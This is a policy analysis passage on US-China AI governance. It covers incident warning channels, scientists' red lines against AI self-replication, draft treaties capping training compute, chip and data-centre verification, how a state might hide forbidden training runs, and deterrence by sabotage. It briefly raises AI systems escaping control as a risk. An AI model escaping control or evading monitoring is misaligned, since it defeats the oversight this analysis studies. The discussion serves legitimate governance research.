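- What should the recipient do, and what happens if a government stays silent? Yuyuan Tantian calls for consequences, but neither government has proposed any.
- Must companies tell their own government? A government can pass on only what it knows.

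Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Even with shared criteria, some doubt would remain, because a government that had launched a cyberattack would also call it an accident. The government receiving the warning would want technical records as proof, but those could reveal how the model works or which defences it had overcome. Each government therefore has a reason to send its warnings late and leave out details.

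Beijing and Washington could start with the cases where they have the least to hide. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests beginning with terrorists and criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in aisafetychina, a newsletter on AI safety in China, recommends joint or parallel exercises on AI risks and work on shared terminology. An exercise would quickly show whether officials on both sides would classify the same event alike.

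### What a hotline leaves alone

The channel does not stop either country from training a more dangerous model. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986, while the hotline between Moscow and Washington was open. The two governments signed a ban on most nuclear tests six weeks after the hotline memorandum, but that treaty came out of separate negotiations that had begun years earlier.

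In the formal models, a warning system changes neither the lead nor the winner's advantage. It also does little for a pacing agreement of the kind Fudenberg and Koh describe, which depends on seeing a rival's progress, because a company could build a far stronger AI system without having an accident to report.

Incident reports could still affect the race by changing what governments believe. Repeated reports of AI systems escaping control might make a pause more attractive to the less worried government, especially if some came from its own laboratories. But they could also convince each side that the other is reckless and must not be allowed to win.

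In the Caixin column, Abiri objects that a warning comes after something has gone wrong, and argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a step in that direction, but sharing a method doesn't oblige anyone to use it. A binding limit would also need a way to check that both sides were complying.

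### China's proposals for wider rules

China also wants rules that apply beyond the two countries. After the Geneva talks, it called for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. A year later, Xi announced a 29-country body and, in Shanghai, called for shared rules and technical standards.

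Washington has moved away from global AI governance. In 2024 the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. But in Shenzhen, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, though he accepted that its harmful elements needed careful management. He did not withdraw from the bilateral dialogue, so a limited deal between the two governments is still easier to imagine than American membership of a Chinese-led organisation.

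Xi's appeals require little sacrifice from China, which is behind. A slowdown would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones if it stopped both at their present level, and a body based in Shanghai would give Beijing influence over the standards other countries adopt. The appeals may still be sincere, because a country can want both influence and protection from runaway AI, but they reveal little about what China would give up. Washington could find out by offering a specific limit that would bind Chinese laboratories as tightly as American ones. Because Trump opposes new restrictions, Beijing has not had to answer such an offer.

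The organisation could help train officials and spread technical standards. It could do much less about the race, since most frontier models come from the United States and China, and a majority vote of other countries would not stop either country.

### Unofficial talks

Researchers and former officials have kept talking when their governments did not, in meetings that diplomats call Track II. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and Brookings (2026) attributes its survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Participants can test ideas before their governments have taken a position, without embarrassing current officials if a proposal fails.

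AI scientists hold a separate series of talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Six months later, in Venice, the group called for an international body through which countries would register advanced models, disclose information about them and agree on warning signs that require action.

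These proposals go well beyond anything Trump and Xi have signed. They show that leading experts in both countries can describe the danger in the same terms, which counters the claim that Chinese and American views of AI risk are too different for an agreement. But the scientists could agree easily because none of them had to give up a military advantage or a product launch. The first red line has also become harder to apply as AI does more of the research. A manager who approves a month of automated work in advance has arguably given the explicit approval the scientists required.

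## A treaty that could be checked and enforced

The understandings that Washington and Beijing reached in 2026 do not limit what either country builds, and the scientists' red lines are not binding. A binding limit would need a clear threshold, a way for each country to check on the other, and a response to cheating. Researchers have drafted agreements that include all three. Their plans for monitoring large data centres look workable, but they are weaker on how to deal with secret research or a great power that openly violates the agreement.

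### Three proposals

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's reply that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a fair objection to a unilateral pause, but the statement does not call for one. Its real weakness is that it specifies no threshold and no inspector, so a government could endorse it without knowing what it had agreed to do.

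A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty with those details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would start the agreement and bring in other countries later. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, so the treaty would stop progress towards it, possibly for decades.

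The draft measures training by the number of calculations it takes. It bans new training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models. Without this second limit, a company could keep improving an old model indefinitely, much as Moonshot turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro.

A ceiling of 10^24 is low, since DeepSeek used about three times as much computing power to train the model on which it built R1. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict at what scale AI becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power every year. People could go on using existing models, so a signatory would give up only future AI.

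The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote "Plan A", a detailed story about how governments could handle AI well. *AI 2040*, which announced the plan in July 2026, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China briefly stop all training, then restart it under a shared ceiling on capability that they raise together. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and have those systems work on alignment. Companies must publish their algorithms and training methods, but not their models' weights.

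| | Statement on Superintelligence | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Development of superintelligence | Large training runs, and research that could lead to superintelligence | The speed at which AI becomes more capable |
| Threshold | None | 10^24 operations | A shared ceiling that rises over time |
| Who inspects | Nobody named | American and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body | Each country's auditors, in the other's data centres |
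| How it ends | Scientific consensus and public support | When alignment research has a record of success over several years | With superintelligence in about 2040, or later if alignment takes longer |

MIRI's draft and Plan A differ mainly over how long a treaty can last. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. He argues that if an AI treaty is likely to collapse too, the world should use the time to make AI safer rather than halt development. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the plan's prediction that a complete halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade and start another dangerous race. Scher and colleagues reply that alignment may take longer than that. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk a good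 deal but still not be enough.

Both groups admit that governments are not ready to sign. According to the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe even if governments follow the plan. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual route in which the two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels and warn each other before major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel of September 2026 fits the second of these steps, but neither country has made the first promise.

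### Counting chips and watching data centres

All the plans for checking compliance start with chips, because chips are much easier to count than ideas. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines TSMC needs. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record nearly every new chip and follow it to a registered data centre. Under MIRI's draft, an owner must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip counts as working until inspectors have seen it destroyed.

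Taiwan's status would complicate a treaty because China does not recognise its government. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections in Taiwan as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States.

Factory inspections do not cover chips that companies have already bought. MIRI's draft gives each country 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sales records would reveal most undeclared clusters. The records would be least reliable for smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Chinese government may not know where all of those chips are.

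Satellites can find the largest sites. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading systems contain more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city. They need substations, transmission lines and cooling equipment, and give off heat that sensors can detect from above. A government could disguise such a site as an aluminium smelter, which uses similar amounts of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting smelters too. The United States and China can already search by satellite without each other's permission.

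On-site inspections need permission but little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave. This would show where the chips are, but not what they are being used for.

### Checking what the chips do

A data centre running a model to answer customers' questions looks much like one training a new model. But chips in a large training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so inspectors could hinder such runs by restricting the connections between groups of chips. They could also rerun a random sample of a data centre's reported work on a computer they trust and check whether the results match.

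The difficulty is doing this without letting a rival read the code or the customers' messages. Plan A relies on monitoring equipment that it estimates engineers could have ready in one to two years. It expects the initial hardware to cost less than $10 billion, and the equipment to add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet, which the project admits in its own assessment. One to two years may be long enough to build the equipment, but probably not to show that it can withstand a determined attack by another government's engineers.

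Chips could do some of the checking themselves, by proving their location to a distant computer or by shutting down unless they regularly received permission to continue. Today's chips were not designed for this. Scher and colleagues note that an owner could refuse to install the necessary software and that a government could probably defeat it, so they treat such checks as a supplement to inspections. Better versions would have to be built into new chips, which would take years to replace the old ones.

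*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics and still finds workable ways to check some agreements. It finds less promise in checking detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons. If that is right, the understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November 2026 would be much harder to check than a limit on training. The report also concludes that research done now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a threat to each country's secrets. Governments therefore have reason to pay for this research before they decide whether they want a treaty.

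People are the last source of information. MIRI's draft protects anyone who reports a violation, cancels contracts that would keep them silent and offers their families asylum. But asylum helps only people who can leave the country, and a Chinese engineer on a secret military project probably could not. A secret project would also need scarce experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and they quote the head of an Amazon laboratory, who would have trusted fewer than 150 people with the computing power to build a frontier model. Intelligence agencies could notice if dozens of these experts stopped publishing or moved to the same remote town.

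### Could a country hide a forbidden training run?

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second. At that rate, a government secretly training a model at the draft's limit of 10^24 operations would need about 32 years with one chip, or about 116 days with a hundred.

Frontier models need far more computing power. In 2023 GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. At that rate, the largest runs of 2026 would use close to 10^27 operations. The table compares the two sizes of run, again assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

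| H100 chips | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^27 operations | Power | Can satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days | 150 megawatts | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years | 15 megawatts | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | 1.5 megawatts | Sometimes |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | 0.15 megawatts | No |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | 0.02 megawatts | No |

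A government could easily hide the smaller run. A hundred H100s cost about $3 million in 2025 and would fit in an ordinary office building. Inspectors would have to find them through sales records, informers or chance, so MIRI's draft requires countries to register clusters as small as 16 chips. Scher and colleagues expect that registering the smallest clusters would take until the second year.

A training run of 10^27 operations is much harder to hide, at least at a single site. Stored chips use no electricity, so a country could conceal 100,000 of them for years, but it could not switch them all on in one place without anyone noticing. It could instead divide them among a thousand buildings. Slow connections between the buildings would make training less efficient, though better methods could reduce that loss. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research on training models across distant sites.

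Cheating would get easier over time, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years, 410 in five and 15 in eight, which is fewer than the draft treaty asks countries to register. A treaty that limited only chips would therefore stop working within a decade, even if nobody smuggled any.

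MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Governments have long restricted nuclear weapons research, but AI research would be harder to restrict because it needs no rare materials and much of it happens on ordinary computers. This restriction also threatens scientific freedom more than any other part of the draft. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on computing power would fail without this one.

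Plan A accepts that some cheating would succeed. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world would have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027. One per cent of that would be the equivalent of a million H100s, enough to perform 10^27 operations in 12 days if they could all work together.

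Plan A nevertheless calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. A developer has to run thousands of experiments to discover what to train, and the legal projects would have about a hundred times as many chips. This argument is reasonable if the hidden project has to make its own discoveries, but Plan A also requires companies to publish their methods, and a hidden project could copy many of them. Plan A therefore proposes making AI more capable mainly by adding chips, which a hidden project would be short of, and holding back better algorithms, which it could copy.

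### Missiles and germs

Two Cold War treaties show how much difference inspection can make. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and watched missiles being destroyed.

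American inspectors also lived for 13 years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow. The factory had made the banned SS-20 missile and was still making the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked very similar to the SS-20's. The inspectors measured vehicles leaving the factory and X-rayed some of the containers. An inspector at a data centre would face much the same problem of telling permitted work from forbidden work without learning everything about it.

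The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as the two governments had agreed. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. Inspections might not have prevented the withdrawal, because the dispute concerned a new weapon that Russia said was legal. Still, the inspections had built confidence for more than a decade, and the treaty did not last long without it.

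The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without any inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but could not prove it.

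Outsiders learned how large the programme was only when one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Some Soviet officials reportedly justified it by assuming that the Americans were cheating too. A treaty without inspections can therefore leave cheats undetected and honest countries unable to prove that they are complying.

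Large data centres, like missiles, are expensive, easy to see and few in number. Research on algorithms is more like work on biological weapons, which a small team can do in a building that looks like any other. Inspectors could probably enforce a limit on the size of training runs about as well as they enforced the INF Treaty's ban on missiles. A ban on research would depend much more on people like Vladimir Pasechnik, who revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

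Kokotajlo sees one reason why an AI treaty might hold better than these two did. A secret superintelligence could harm the country that built it or be used to seize power there, whereas nuclear weapons very rarely harm their owners and are of little use for seizing power at home. But these dangers will deter a government only if it believes they are real, and Soviet leaders kept their biological weapons programme even after its anthrax had killed Soviet citizens.

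### Who would punish a violation?

Under MIRI's draft, a country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is not good enough, the accuser can ask for an inspection, and the suspected country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. The treaty's council can call for sanctions or make a country give up chips. As a last resort, any member may take limited action, including military action, against a project that is trying to build superintelligence, but must stop once the project has ended.

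These procedures would work better against a small country than against the United States or China. Those two are the council's first members, and it decides by consensus, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. The draft could adopt a similar rule, but its two-member council would first have to grow.

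Both governments would still use their own intelligence agencies to look for violations, and vetoing an inspection would look like an admission. The accuser would then have to choose between ignoring the violation, leaving the treaty and using force. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, but nobody could make a great power wait that long if it had already decided to race.

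Plan A tries to solve this by giving each country power over the other's new data centres. New American data centres would be built in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily seize or destroy them. Their chips would also need regular messages from the rival to keep running. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose what they had built under it, leaving them roughly where they started. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

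They need it because Plan A lets the number of chips keep growing. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares those chips to firewood stacked in a city that is trying to keep out a fire. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. In Gan's model of a pause, an agreement also becomes harder to enforce as computing power grows.

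Davidson doubts above all that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could replace them, which by then would make up most of the economy. And it would gain little, because the United States could already have copied its best models elsewhere. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks can expect retaliation, but here fear of retaliation would discourage the country trying to enforce the deal.

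Davidson therefore leans towards freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could easily add chips later if that went well, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. The drawback is that algorithms leak to secret projects. *Additional research for Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project itself, accepts that a version based on limiting chips would be easier to enforce. It might also be easier to negotiate, since few governments would put their most valuable industry within reach of a rival's army.

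But Washington would also object to Plan A because it gives up most of the American lead. China would almost catch up in chips and would have access to every published algorithm. Davidson thinks that if the deal then failed, China would be in a much better position to win the race than it is today. Alexander argues that China is losing, so a tie that both sides enforce would suit it. An agreement that reduced both countries' computing power in proportion would benefit China less, but China would then have less reason to sign it.

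### Deterrence without a treaty

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described a form of enforcement that requires no treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that saw a rival close to dominating the world through AI would disable the rival's project. Each side would expect this, so neither would try to dominate. According to Longterm Wiki, they claim this situation already exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls Plan A's compute destruction a version of the same idea.

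The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because neither could survive one. According to Longterm Wiki, critics at MIRI, RAND and another think tank consider the comparison weak. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the threatened response is annihilation, whereas an AI project can grow gradually inside an ordinary company and sabotage would probably only delay it.

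Critics also doubt that a state would see the danger in time. It could detect a large data centre but not a better algorithm, and it might have only weeks to act if AI improved very quickly near the end of the race. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make their data centres more transparent to each other, and they expect states to track advanced chips out of self-interest. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* compares this with the United States wanting Russia to keep track of its nuclear material, because terrorists who obtained it could not be deterred. That is a good reason for each country to track its own chips, but not a reason to show those records to its rival.

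Another objection is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. A training run of a certain size would be easy to define, but it might produce nothing dangerous. AI that does most AI research would be a better warning sign. However, American laboratories are already approaching that point, so China could argue that they had reached it, and Washington would disagree. Under the proposal, governments would tell each other in advance how they would respond to specific steps. That would reduce the risk of surprise, but each side would have a reason to set the threshold just beyond what its own laboratories had achieved.

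The most serious objection is that an attack could lead to war. The country under attack might not know whether the attacker would stop at one data centre, and might strike back before finding out. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centres far from cities and starting with the mildest measures. These precautions would save lives in a limited attack, but they would also make the first step easier to take. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about deterrence partly for this reason.

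The proposal's supporters also see deterrence as a first step towards cooperation and agreed inspections. This is its most promising use. A state that intends to stop a dangerous project needs to know where the chips are and how they are being used, and inspectors can tell it this more reliably than spies can. Fear of sabotage might therefore persuade governments to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. But if they never accept them, each side would be threatening projects it could not see clearly, which would be more dangerous than having no deterrence policy.

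### Public support for limits

Most Americans say they want limits on AI. Polling by the Future of Life Institute found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such a ban, but Roussel and colleagues report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the result. In 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. About 60 per cent supported a six-month pause that year.

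Roussel and colleagues treat these polls as one sign that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. The polls show that the concern reaches well beyond researchers, but not that it has grown, because the pollsters asked different questions in different years.

The questions were also easy to agree with. Few people would want an uncontrollable superintelligence, and someone who believes that companies will soon make it safe could support the condition without wanting any delay. Respondents did not have to say whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, slower medical research or a smaller lead over China. A poll that included those drawbacks would measure support for a treaty like MIRI's much better.

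Polls of Americans also don't measure opinion in China, where the leadership can more easily ignore the public. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve a formal treaty. A president could make a less formal agreement without that vote, but the next president could abandon it as easily.
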